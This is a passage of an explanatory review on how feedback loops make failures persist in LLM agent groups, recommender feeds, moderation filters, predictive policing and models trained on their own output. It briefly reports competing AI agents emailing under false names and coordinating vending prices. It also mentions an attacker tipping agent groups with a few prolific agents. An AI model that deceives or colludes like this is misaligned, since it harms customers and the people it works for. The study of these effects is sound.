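In the copying model, the number of fixed agents needed to tip a group rises with how strongly its members copy each other. With no bias, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 4 fixed agents per 100 ordinary ones at a copying strength of 1.2, about 19 at a strength of 2, and about 41 at a strength of 4. A small minority can therefore tip a group whose members copy only just strongly enough to maintain a majority. But such a group is also easy to tip back, and if it has only 50 members, chance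 alone will soon tip it back. The groups that stay in a bad state longest generally take more fixed agents to tip into it.

But an attacker may not need many agents to provide that push. Each agent reacts to the opinions it sees, so a few agents that post far more often than the others could look like a large group. De Marzo and colleagues point out this possibility but did not test it.

Fixed agents that hold the opposing opinion can bring a group back, as the return half of the sweep shows. Restarting the group from an even split can also work, because on the gender question evenly split groups always returned to the model's default opinion. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem, because each would give its usual answer when it could not see the others.

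### Songs that become popular by chance

De Marzo and colleagues gave each group its starting majority, but Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) let majorities form on their own in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*. They adapted the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which Salganik, Dodds and Watts had people download unfamiliar songs in several separate online markets.

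The new version used 48 songs written by an AI system, and the agents saw only titles and lyrics. Each agent chose four titles, read those lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 separate worlds:

| Type of world | Number of worlds | Agents in each | What the agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | No earlier recommendations |
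| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | The number of recommendations for each song, in random order |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | The same numbers, with the most recommended songs first |

That makes 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Every world began with no recommendations. All the agents in a world ran the same model but had different invented backgrounds and musical tastes.

In every model, seeing the numbers moved recommendations away from the independent choices, and different songs became popular in different worlds. The first 30 agents had a lasting influence. Their choices predicted later agents' recommendations better than the songs' popularity in the independent world did, in all 13 models when the lists were sorted and in 12 when the order was random.

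People in the original experiment gradually corrected such early accidents. Hashemi and colleagues found that human choices moved closer to independent judgement between the first and second halves of 15 of the 16 worlds. With sorted lists, the average correlation between a song's popularity and its independent appeal rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Some of the models' worlds moved closer to independent judgement and others moved away from it, and with sorted lists the average change was close to zero.

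The comparison with people is rough. The human participants listened to music by real bands, downloaded songs instead of recommending them and could sample as many as they liked. Hashemi and colleagues say ruling out these differences as the cause would require a matched human experiment. They also note that the models might have corrected themselves in a longer run.

The result of this experiment is closer to path dependence, as with the two help lines whose new customers follow earlier ones. It does not show a failure that outlasts its trigger, because the researchers never removed the first 30 agents' recommendations from the totals. It adds evidence that a group of agents can move away from its members' independent judgement without an attacker or an imposed majority, and that later choices do not reliably bring the group back.

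To test for persistence, researchers could give one weak song a false lead and later restore the true numbers. Hiding the numbers should immediately make each new agent judge independently, because nothing else passes from one agent to the next.

### Do more capable models copy less?

In the song experiment, more capable models herded less. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its distance from independent judgement was −0.85 with sorted lists and −0.55 with lists in random order. When the lists were sorted, non-reasoning models moved about three times as far from independent judgement as reasoning models. But the more capable models did not reliably correct themselves either.

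De Marzo and colleagues found the opposite tendency. In all three model families they compared, the larger model usually copied the majority more, although the difference was large in only one. They had switched reasoning off or set it to a minimum, and their agents saw only the names of the two opinions and who supported each, whereas the song agents could read the lyrics. Capable models may follow others closely when they have no other information and rely on them less when they can judge for themselves, but neither experiment tested this.

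One of the checks by Hashemi and colleagues fits that explanation. When they let each agent assess 12 songs instead of four, the recommendations stayed closer to independent judgement, although the main pattern remained.

### Two outcomes near a boundary

Rewards can also draw a group towards one of two outcomes. Qian (2026) studied this in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, using groups of 20 agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Qian published the predictions and the rules for judging them before running the experiment.

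The agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions and could see the reward for each one. Position 0 was the target and carried a bonus. A competing reward rose gradually to a peak at position 12. Agents also received a small extra reward for choosing the same position as their neighbours. Qian tried nine combinations of the bonus and the competing reward, with eight runs of each.

The theory predicted that a stronger competing reward would draw the group gradually further from the target. Qian could not test this properly because the theory assumes that agents remain spread out, and in all 72 runs they clustered closely. When the bonus was larger than the peak reward, all 20 agents chose the target in every measured round. When the competing reward was much larger than the bonus, they gathered at or near its peak.

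Both outcomes appeared only when the two payments were similar in size. With a bonus of 6 and a peak reward of 8.4, seven groups settled near the reward and one settled almost exactly on the target. All eight runs had the same conditions, so chance early in each run probably decided the outcome.

A bistable system would produce this result, but the experiment did not test for hysteresis. Each run started afresh and lasted 18 rounds, and Qian did not raise and lower the payments within a run. We therefore do not know whether a group that had settled near the reward would stay there after the reward fell.

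Qian also made a smaller comparison that the published rules did not fully cover. Starting from the same combination, adding 0.5 to the bonus did not bring groups to the target, while subtracting 0.5 from the setting that controls the competing reward brought all eight new groups there. The changes were unequal because that setting is multiplied by 12 at the peak, so the second change cut the peak competing reward from 8.4 to 2.4. The comparison supports the idea of a sharp boundary, but it does not show that reducing a bad incentive works better than strengthening a good one.

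*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a tipping point in a more complicated simulation. In the main experiments, 25 GPT-4o agents worked in shared factories, exchanged messages, and could give each other resources or attack each other. An agent that ran out of resources disappeared. Factories with too few workers were inefficient, so losing some agents could lead to the loss of more, much as sparse yeast populations die out.

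Zhang and colleagues estimated from changes in the population that it had one stable level and a tipping point 19 agents below it. When they prompted the agents to give up benevolence as a value, the gap shrank to 5.4 agents, so a much smaller loss could start a collapse. Each agent's values stayed the same throughout a run, so this experiment did not remove a trigger either. The loss of all of a community's members is also permanent, since nobody is left to rebuild it.

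### Mixed groups and real work

The group experiments show that language models can produce the feedback needed for a lasting failure, but most of the groups were unusually uniform. All the agents in each group ran the same model, and De Marzo's agents had only two choices and could not look anything up. De Marzo and colleagues also tried five wordings of the prompt. They found the same S-shaped curve each time, but the fitted numbers changed enough that some pairs could be bistable with one wording and not with another. Larger groups may be slightly more vulnerable, because in tests with up to 500 agents, copying stayed as strong or became stronger as groups grew, while bias tended to weaken.

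The copying model gives an idea of how a mixed group might behave. Suppose there is no bias. If half the agents have a copying strength of 2 and half have 0.5, the average is 1.25, which is above 1, so the group can still hold a majority for either side. If three quarters have the lower strength, the average is 0.875 and no majority lasts. Adding agents that copy less can therefore remove the bad state, but only if there are enough of them.

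Adding models from different companies may help less than hoped. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models tended to favour the same opinions. Shared preferences would help a group abandon a majority opinion that all its models disfavour, but not one that they all favour for a bad reason.

Facts and tools could also help by letting agents check an answer. The evidence should act like a stronger bias towards the correct option, and in the copying model a strong enough bias removes the bad state completely. This depends on the agents checking. In the song experiment, popularity influenced which lyrics the agents read, so they might never read the lyrics of a good song with few recommendations.

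The vending competition is one test with different models and a more realistic task. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and could email one another under false names. Vending Times reports that they began to coordinate their prices, and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. The coordination did not last, perhaps because an agent could win customers by charging less, whereas De Marzo's agents had nothing to gain by leaving the majority. This suggests that results from agents with nothing at stake may not carry over to agents that compete, though one competition cannot show that groups of different models are safe.

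## Recommender systems and their users

In the song experiment, earlier agents' recommendations influenced which lyrics later agents read. Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, products or posts to show each person, form a similar loop with human users. The system shows a person a few items, and the person picks from them. The system logs each click, follow or minute of watching and uses the log to decide what to show next. A recommender that retrains on this log learns partly from its own output, because the log shows little difference between films that people didn't want and films they were never shown.

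Three kinds of stored state can let past events keep affecting this loop: the popularity of each item, the accounts a person follows, and the person's own tastes. A company can quickly delete or reweight its popularity data, but usually only the user edits the list of accounts they follow, and nobody can directly restore a person's earlier tastes.

A recommender system cannot observe users' tastes, so it estimates them, and the estimate can drift while the tastes stay the same. In the simulation in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), the average popularity of recommended items rose over repeated rounds. The system's estimate of which genres users preferred drifted from its starting point, although their real preferences had not changed. Correcting the estimate should be enough to fix a feed that has narrowed in this way. If the users' tastes have changed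 too, a corrected estimate may lead back to the same narrow feed.

### A catalogue that forgets its films

Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015) made an early explicit claim of hysteresis in recommenders in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*. They began with real ratings from two film services. The MovieLens data had 943 users, 1,682 films and 82,520 links, each joining a user to a film they had rated at least three out of five. The Netflix sample had 1,014 users and 2,049 films.

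At each step of the simulation, every user drops their oldest link and adds one to a new film, so the number of films per user stays constant while the popularity of each film changes. In the main runs, users always choose from a personal list of 20 recommendations and favour the top of the list, so the tenth film is a tenth as likely to be chosen as the first.

To build the list, the algorithm compares each new film with the films the user already has. If *n* people like both of two films, and the films have *k*₁ and *k*₂ fans in total, their similarity is

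*n*/(*k*₁*k*₂)^θ.

The parameter θ controls whether the algorithm favours popular or niche films. Suppose a user likes a film with 100 fans. A blockbuster has 400 fans, 60 of whom also like that film, while a niche film has ten fans, five of whom do. At θ = 0, the blockbuster scores 60 and the niche film scores 5, so the blockbuster ranks higher. At θ = 1, the blockbuster scores 60/(100 × 400), or 0.0015, and the niche film scores 5/(100 × 10), or 0.005, so the niche film ranks higher.

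Zeng and colleagues measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all films are equally popular and 1 when a single film has all the links.

| Gini coefficient | MovieLens | Netflix |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| After rewiring with θ = 0 (favours popular films) | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| After rewiring with θ = 1 (favours niche films) | 0.31 | 0.28 |

These runs all started from the original data. To look for hysteresis, the researchers then started new runs from the end states and changed θ. An even catalogue switched to θ = 0 became as concentrated as before, but a concentrated catalogue switched to θ = 1 evened out only partly.

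The proposed explanation is that information is lost. Once a film has no fans left, it shares none with any other film, so its similarity to every other film is zero and the algorithm cannot recommend it at any value of θ.

That makes the result closer to permanent loss than to bistability, because even the setting most favourable to niche films left some of them forgotten. Only information from outside the loop could bring them back. The paper also reports hysteresis when users sometimes choose films for themselves. Users can then rediscover any film, so the loss is no longer permanent. This is better evidence of a self-sustaining state, if the runs lasted long enough for rediscovered films to gain a following.

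A real service may also have information on a film's genre and cast, so it could recommend the film before anyone has watched it. Data from Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens show popular items taking a larger share over time, as the model predicts, but advertising or a change in the audience could have the same effect.

In the model, preventing concentration reduced accuracy less than reversing it did. Accuracy at predicting which films users liked peaked at a θ of about 0.6. Raising θ enough to hold concentration at its original level lowered accuracy from that peak by 17 percent on MovieLens and 12 percent on Netflix.

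### When tastes run away and when they settle

Zeng and colleagues modelled changes in popularity, and later work also modelled changes in users' tastes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which a person's interest in an item rises slightly with each click and falls each time they see the item and ignore it. Higher interest makes the next click more likely. With nothing to pull it back, interest in an item that keeps appearing rises or falls without limit. In a simulation with 100 items, shown five at a time, every system except one that recommended at random soon narrowed its recommendations to the five items whose appeal grew most.

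Whether interest keeps growing or falling without limit depends partly on the person. In a simple version of the model, interest *x* becomes (1 + *k*)*x* + *b* after each exposure, and the balance point, where interest stays the same, is −*b*/*k*. If *k* is 0.1, any distance from the balance point grows by 10 percent each time. People who tire of things they have seen too often have a negative *k*. If it is −0.1, the distance shrinks by 10 percent each time, so interest settles at the balance point. With *b* at 0.2, that level is 2, whatever the person's interest was at the start.

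The recommender's design also matters. Jiang and colleagues showed that a recommender can prevent runaway interest by limiting how often it shows each item. To guarantee this, it needs a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, and it has to keep trying them. In their simulations, new items slowed the runaway but did not stop it when the recommender always showed whatever the user already liked best. Random error was not a reliable protection either. Adding a little to a perfectly informed recommender made tastes run away faster, because the recommender sometimes found items whose appeal grew more quickly.

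Forgetting also limits the loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, used almost the same model and found that runaway growth in a user's interests is not stopped by random noise but is stopped by occasional restarts, in which the user loses interest in an item and begins afresh. If interest grows by an average of 0.005 per step and restarts once every 100 steps, their formula gives an expected interest below about 0.5.

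These two papers are about whether interest grows forever, not whether a narrow feed outlasts its cause. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) comes closer to the second question. In its model, the system learns a user's taste from ratings, while each recommendation shifts that taste slightly towards the recommended item. A parameter *a* sets how strongly the system favours items it predicts the user will like.

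When *a* is zero, the system recommends at random, and every user ends up with the same taste. When *a* is large, the system settles on one kind of item, and the user comes to prefer it. In an example with three kinds of item, users with different starting tastes all ended at the same point when *a* was 7 and at different points when it was 8. This resembles the change in the copying model when copying strength passes 1. In this example, the paper's general formula guarantees a single outcome only when *a* is below 1, so its limit is conservative, like the safe-load rule for servers.

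Lowering *a* should therefore free a user from a narrow taste, but this may take a long time. Under the model's assumptions, each recommendation influences a user's taste less than the one before. After 1,000 recommendations, the same change of taste takes about ten times as many further recommendations as after 100.

A feed can also get stuck on one kind of video without any change in the user's taste. Le Merrer, Tredan and Yesilkanat (2023), in *Modeling Rabbit-Holes on YouTube*, describe a recommender that bases each recommendation on the user's last ten videos. If four of them are children's videos, the next recommendation has a 40 percent chance of being a children's video. If the user always follows the recommendations, all ten videos eventually end up being of one kind by chance, and the other kind is never recommended again. Watching a single video of the other kind, found through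 a search, would make that kind possible again, so the feed stays stuck only if users never choose videos for themselves.

Le Merrer and colleagues also ran automated accounts on YouTube in early 2022. After the accounts watched videos from children's channels, the share of recommended videos that were unavailable on YouTube Kids fell from 94 to 42 percent, mostly within three videos. The accounts did not then watch something else, so the experiment did not test whether a narrowed feed widens again.

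### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The strongest evidence about real users comes from X, formerly Twitter. In 2023, X let people choose between two feeds. The chronological one showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic one reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's involvement, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026).

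The polling company YouGov recruited people in the United States who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76 percent of them used the algorithmic feed, the default. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second. About 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

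This produced four groups, because some people in each starting group stayed where they were and others switched.

| At the end of the experiment | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of policy priorities in line with Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
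| Called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Followed political activists | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.8% |

Turning the algorithm on raised every figure, by 2.3 to 7.4 percentage points. All the increases were statistically significant except the one for political activists, which was just short of significance. Turning the algorithm off caused no statistically significant change in any figure.

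Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved the index 0.02, also in a conservative direction. That second comparison involved three times as many people, so a reversal as large as the original shift would almost certainly have shown up.

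Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this firmly.

Although a change in political opinion is not in itself a failure, the experiment is relevant here because the effect appeared in only one direction, as it would in a system with hysteresis.

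### How the effect could last

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. In the algorithmic feed, conservative posts were about 20 percent more common, posts by political activists were 27 percent more common, and posts by news organisations were 58 percent less common.

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people start following accounts the algorithm shows them. They recorded which accounts 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study. Among people who began with the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists than those who did not switch. People who switched the algorithm off followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who kept it on.

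The researchers then compared what people would see in their chronological feeds. People who had switched to the algorithm would see 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than people who had stayed on the chronological feed. This is the most direct evidence that the accounts people follow can prolong the algorithm's influence after they turn it off. But only 599 people across all four groups supplied these data at the end, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

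Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. The people who turned it off had been using it before the study began, whereas those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Random assignment makes each effect credible on its own, but it does not make these two starting groups comparable. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they acknowledge that personality could still explain it. For example, people who want more control over what they see might both choose the chronological feed and react more strongly to an algorithmic one.

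The table gives some support for a lasting effect. After seven weeks with the algorithm, former chronological users gave answers close to those of long-term algorithm users, and people who left the algorithm stayed at about that level. We would expect this if the algorithm changed opinions lastingly, although the similar averages in the two groups could also be a coincidence.

Even if the followed accounts explain the asymmetry, that is persistence rather than a sustaining loop, because a list of accounts stays the same until somebody edits it. A loop would require the new accounts to lead the user to more accounts of the same kind, perhaps by reposting them, fast enough to replace any the user dropped. The experiment did not test whether this happens.

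A longer experiment could test whether the accounts people follow sustain the algorithm's effect on their opinions after it is turned off. Researchers would switch users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one for seven weeks, then back for another seven. With consent, they would also remove the accounts that some users had begun to follow in the first period. If opinions returned to their earlier level only in this group, the followed accounts had sustained the effect. To test for a feedback loop, researchers could remove only half of the new accounts and see whether people soon followed similar ones while the algorithm was still off.

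### Why switching a feed off may show nothing

An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram seemed to show that feed algorithms have little political influence. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the platforms' owner, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this changed how much political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation.

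The results from X suggest that the algorithm in Meta's 2020 experiment may have had an influence that persisted after it was turned off. X's algorithm would also have looked harmless if the researchers had only turned it off. Meta's partners would have found the same result whether the algorithm had never influenced users or its influence had persisted. Only turning it on for people who had not been using it could distinguish these possibilities, and the experiment did not do that. The platforms also differ, so an effect on X in 2023 does not show that Facebook had one in 2020.

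Experiments in which people left Facebook altogether offer a clue about where the influence is stored. Leaving in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Leaving before the 2020 election reduced reported support for Trump, although that result missed the significance threshold set in advance. People who leave stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow, while people who only turn off the algorithm still see them. If that explains the difference in results, people's opinions persist only with continued exposure, and the list of followed accounts is the more important stored state. But people who leave also spend their time differently and see other news, so this evidence is indirect.

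### Escaping from a narrow video feed

What a person watches shapes their feed more on TikTok and YouTube than on a feed of followed accounts. Researchers can therefore test whether users can escape a narrowed feed by having automated accounts watch one kind of video for a while and then change their behaviour. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier studies found that feeds tended strongly to narrow, but that accounts could reverse this by deliberately switching to other content. This is consistent with a system that has one stable state for each pattern of behaviour. The paper also warns that audits of TikTok are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

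The most careful recent test is *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used each account in TikTok's mobile app to search for one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting), watch 25 videos and then go through 200 recommended ones, watching only those on the topic. By the end, the topic had made up 38 to 45 percent of the recommended videos. In accounts that skipped every video, the share was 8.5 percent for cooking and 1.5 percent for the other two topics.

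The researchers then copied each trained account's viewing history to several new accounts, so that accounts with the same history could behave differently. In a first test, on cooking, they followed each account through another 200 videos.

| What the account did with cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% |

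The last figure did not differ significantly from that of an account with no history of watching cooking videos. In 15 later runs across all three topics, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in five. However, the button is hard to find because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

The accounts that skipped every video behaved just like the untrained accounts and differed only in their history, so the remaining cooking videos came from the stored record of past viewing. In the later runs, the amount of topic content kept falling as the accounts went on skipping, which is a sign of slow recovery. Real users might recover faster, because they would probably watch something else instead of skipping every video.

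Kaplan and colleagues also report that many accounts "relapsed" after they started to watch the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse when such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than an identical one that kept rejecting them. This happened in 11 of 15 runs after skipping and in five of 15 after "Not Interested". A recommender that responds only to current behaviour would produce the same result. To show that the recommender had retained the old interest, the researchers would have needed to compare these accounts with new ones watching the topic for the first time. Retained interest would have made the videos increase faster in the old accounts.

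Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, found only a partial escape on three Chinese video platforms. They trained AI agents to imitate how long two real people watched different videos. Each agent ran for 400 steps with the imitated preferences and then for another 400 with those preferences reversed, so that it lingered on videos it would have skipped and vice versa. They scored the change in the mix of categories from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap).

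The scores ranged from 0.11 on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, to 0.34 on Bilibili. In the run with the highest score, comedy fell from 17.5 to 6.25 percent of the feed, while two categories of music performance that had not been in the top ten rose to a combined 18.5 percent. Zhao and colleagues interpret the low scores as inertia in the algorithms.

The measurements don't fully support that interpretation. Each score averages over the whole second period, including the time when the platform was still adjusting, so a stuck feed and one that was slow to change could get the same score. A score of 1 is also an unrealistic standard, since even two strangers' feeds would share some categories. It would be better to compare the feed with that of an account that had behaved in the reversed way from the beginning. If the two feeds became alike after enough videos, the influence of the old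 history would have faded. The study is also based on only two people's habits.

### What a reset button can reset

TikTok lets users refresh their entire feed or block keywords, but Kaplan and colleagues tested neither. A refresh would be close to the last step of the test for a lasting failure, because it is meant to change only the stored record. Researchers could refresh half of a group of identical accounts, have all of them behave the same way afterwards, and compare them with new accounts. If the refreshed accounts matched the new ones, the refresh would have worked on the company's side.

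Automated accounts cannot show what would happen to a person, because researchers program the accounts' tastes. After a refresh, people might choose the same kinds of video again, either because they always liked them or because the old feed had changed their tastes. To tell these two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what people liked before the feed narrowed, and then follow them long enough after the refresh to see whether those earlier tastes came back.

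## Content moderation and models trained on their own decisions

Online platforms use automated filters to remove posts, videos and accounts that break their rules. Like recommenders, these filters can learn from records they helped create. People can usually still find a film in the catalogue after a recommender stops suggesting it. But when a filter removes a harmless post, other users can't see it, so the mistake stays hidden unless the author appeals.

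A temporary moderation error could persist in three ways. The next version of the filter may learn from the mistaken removals. Appeals may arrive faster than reviewers can answer them. Or the people affected may leave the platform, which changes the filter's training data.

### A false rule that outlives a spam wave

Suppose 1,000 posts a week on a platform contain the words "free tickets". Of these, 950 come from people giving away seats they can't use, and 50 are spam. Every week the company retrains its filter on the previous week's records. The filter removes all posts with these words if the records list more than half of them as spam. The records are accurate for visible posts, because users report all the spam and nothing else. A removed post is recorded as spam unless its author appeals and wins.

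One week, spammers add 9,000 posts, and the filter learns to remove posts containing the phrase. After the spammers give up, 40 of the 950 harmless authors appeal and win each week.

| Week | Posts with the phrase | Actual spam | What the filter does | Recorded as spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary) | 1,000 | 5% | Shows them | 5% |
| 2 (spam wave) | 10,000 | 90.5% | Shows them | 90.5% |
| 3 (wave over) | 1,000 | 5% | Removes them | 96% |
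| 4 and later | 1,000 | 5% | Removes them | 96% |

Of the removals, 95 percent are now wrong, though 96 percent are recorded as correct. The filter is bistable, because the same mix of posts keeps the rule off in week 1 and on in week 4. Appeals would end the rule only if at least 500 of the 950 authors won one in a single week. On the real YouTube, creators appealed fewer than 3 percent of video removals in the second quarter of 2020, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). That figure includes removals of videos that did break the rules, whose makers had less reason to appeal.

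The stored state is the previous week's labels, so a reset is simple. If staff checked one week's removals by hand, the records would show 5 percent spam and the filter would let the posts through again. Users' reports would then keep the records accurate.

The sharp cutoff creates the two stable states. A filter that instead removed a random share of the posts, equal to the share recorded as spam, would be a bad filter but would have no hysteresis. It would settle at removing about 56 percent of the posts whether or not there had been a wave.

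### Checking a random sample

Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers, recommends exempting a random 1 percent of traffic from a spam filter and using those examples for training. On the hypothetical platform, about ten posts with the phrase would get through each week, and users would label them correctly. If 5 percent of such posts are spam, the chance that more than half of the ten are spam is about three in a million, so one week's sample would almost certainly be enough to remove the false rule.

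The engineers have to train on the sample alone. If they mixed the ten correct labels with the 990 automatic ones, the recorded share of spam would fall only from 96 to 95 percent, and the rule would remain.

The exemption lets some spam through. Google calculates that a filter that normally blocks 75 percent of spam would still block at least 74 percent, but warns that the method becomes less practical for filters that block 95 percent or more. This is probably because the exemption would increase the small amount of spam that gets past such a filter by about a fifth. Mistakes involving rare phrases also take longer to detect. If a false rule affects 20 posts a week, a 1 percent sample catches one of them every five weeks on average. Platforms cannot publish suspected child abuse images to see whether users report them, but people can review a random sample of the removals without putting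 anything back online.

### Appeals that pile up and users who leave

A backlog of appeals usually clears, but slowly. Suppose reviewers can answer 1,000 appeals a day and normally receive 800. A faulty filter brings in 3,000 a day for a week, which leaves 14,000 unanswered. After the company repairs the filter, the backlog shrinks by 200 a day and is gone in 70 days. The backlog would sustain itself only if waiting created more work, as it does when users of an overloaded server retry their requests. If the delay led 300 people a day to file a second appeal, reviewers would receive 1,100 a day and fall further behind.

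Users leaving could be harder to reverse, because even a random sample would not reveal it. Suppose most of the people giving away tickets get tired of losing their posts and stop writing them, leaving 40 harmless posts a week and the 50 that are spam. Now 56 percent of the posts with the phrase are spam, so an accurate sample supports the rule. Correcting the old labels would not help unless the users came back.

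The opposite error could persist in the same way. If a platform fails to remove harassment for a while and the targets leave, fewer people remain to report it. Both cases are hypothetical, since the real episodes described below lack data on who left and what the filter learned afterwards.

### Police patrols and the urn

A similar loop can arise in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop with an urn of balls. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball for one in area B. Every day somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the police to the matching area. If they find a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. In the model, patrols find crime at its true rate, so any distortion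 comes from where the police are sent.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random level that depends on the starting records and early luck. This is path dependence, by the same process as with the two help lines whose customers follow earlier ones. If the rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. With rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, B would get 52 percent of patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime, but in the urn model its share moves towards 100 percent. This is not hysteresis, because the final state is the same whatever the starting records.

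The drift can also be extremely slow. On average, when A's records have grown by a factor of *x*, B's have grown by a factor of *x*^1.1. If the two areas start with equal records, A's would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B held 90 percent of the total. The drift is much faster when crime rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents. They used estimates of drug use as the true crime rate and gave each record a 1 percent chance of being deleted each day. The busier area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but its share moved towards 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

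Residents' reports reduce the error because people in both areas can call the police, regardless of where the patrols are. If reports and discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60 percent of patrols, close to the correct share. This calculation assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, and the researchers cite considerable evidence that they do not.

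The paper's correction discards some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90 percent of patrols go to A, the software keeps only 10 percent of the crimes found in A and 90 percent of those found in B. The records then grow in proportion to the true crime rates. The researchers tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial policing program, in 300 simulated year-long runs. PredPol's predictions varied wildly between runs without the correction, but fluctuated around the correct ratio with it.

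This correction requires at least some patrols in every area. It would not help the invented platform, because the filter removes every post with the phrase and leaves no observations to give more weight to. A random sample of posts would supply those observations.

### How far an error can grow

Most systems learn from a mixture of human labels and their own. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out how far a bias can grow in that case. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the current model labels *k*, and developers train the next model on everything so far. Suppose each model adds a bias of at most δ to whatever is already in its training data. The model supplies a share *a* = *k*/(*m* + *k*) of the new labels, so at most that share of the bias returns in later data. The bias adds up in the same way as failed tasks that create new tasks, so the total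 is at most

δ/(1 − *a*) = δ(*m* + *k*)/*m*.

The bias can reach at most 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80 percent, but it has no limit without human labels.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses its answers. Suppose two thirds of the people in a set of photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the photos distinguishes them. A model that always picks the likelier answer labels everyone a nurse, so the next dataset contains too many nurses. A model that randomly labels two thirds of the people as nurses mislabels some individuals but keeps the overall share correct.

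Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three experiments. In one, half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80 percent of the labels, the share of images it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy had improved by 1.6 points because it had more data. In another, models labelled people in photos of activities such as cooking, where 70 percent of the people were women. The first model already labelled 90 percent as women. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when models supplied 80 percent of the labels and 95 percent when they supplied half.

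The third experiment used GPT-2, an early language model, and counted the quotation marks in its text as a sign of repetition. When the model chose its words partly at random, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over the experiment. When it searched for the most likely text, the average count rose from 2.5 to 5.7. This second increase exceeded the bound because that way of choosing text does not meet the bound's assumptions.

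None of these experiments removed the source of a bias to see whether it faded, but the equations suggest that it would fade slowly. Suppose one batch of bad labels enters the data, and every later model copies the proportions in its data exactly. New human labels then dilute the error. To halve it, the dataset must grow to four times its size if half of the new labels are human, and to 32 times if only a fifth are. With 50,000 examples at the start and 5,000 more each round, as in the image experiments, that takes about 30 rounds in the first case and 310 in the second. Anyone who watched for only a few rounds could easily mistake this slow recovery for a self-sustaining failure.

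### Models that lose rare cases

Generative models, which produce text or images, can also degrade when they learn from their own output, a problem researchers call model collapse. According to *Future of AI Models* (2025), one cause is that a model's output contains too many common cases and too few rare ones, so the next model trains on even less variety. The paper also points to chance errors in finite samples, which build up from one model to the next.

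Suppose one post in 1,000 is in a minority language, and a model generates each language with the same probability as in the original data. If the model writes 1,000 posts, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them is in that language. If developers then train the next model only on these posts, it cannot learn the language, and neither can any later model trained only on its output. The loss is permanent unless somebody has kept the original data.

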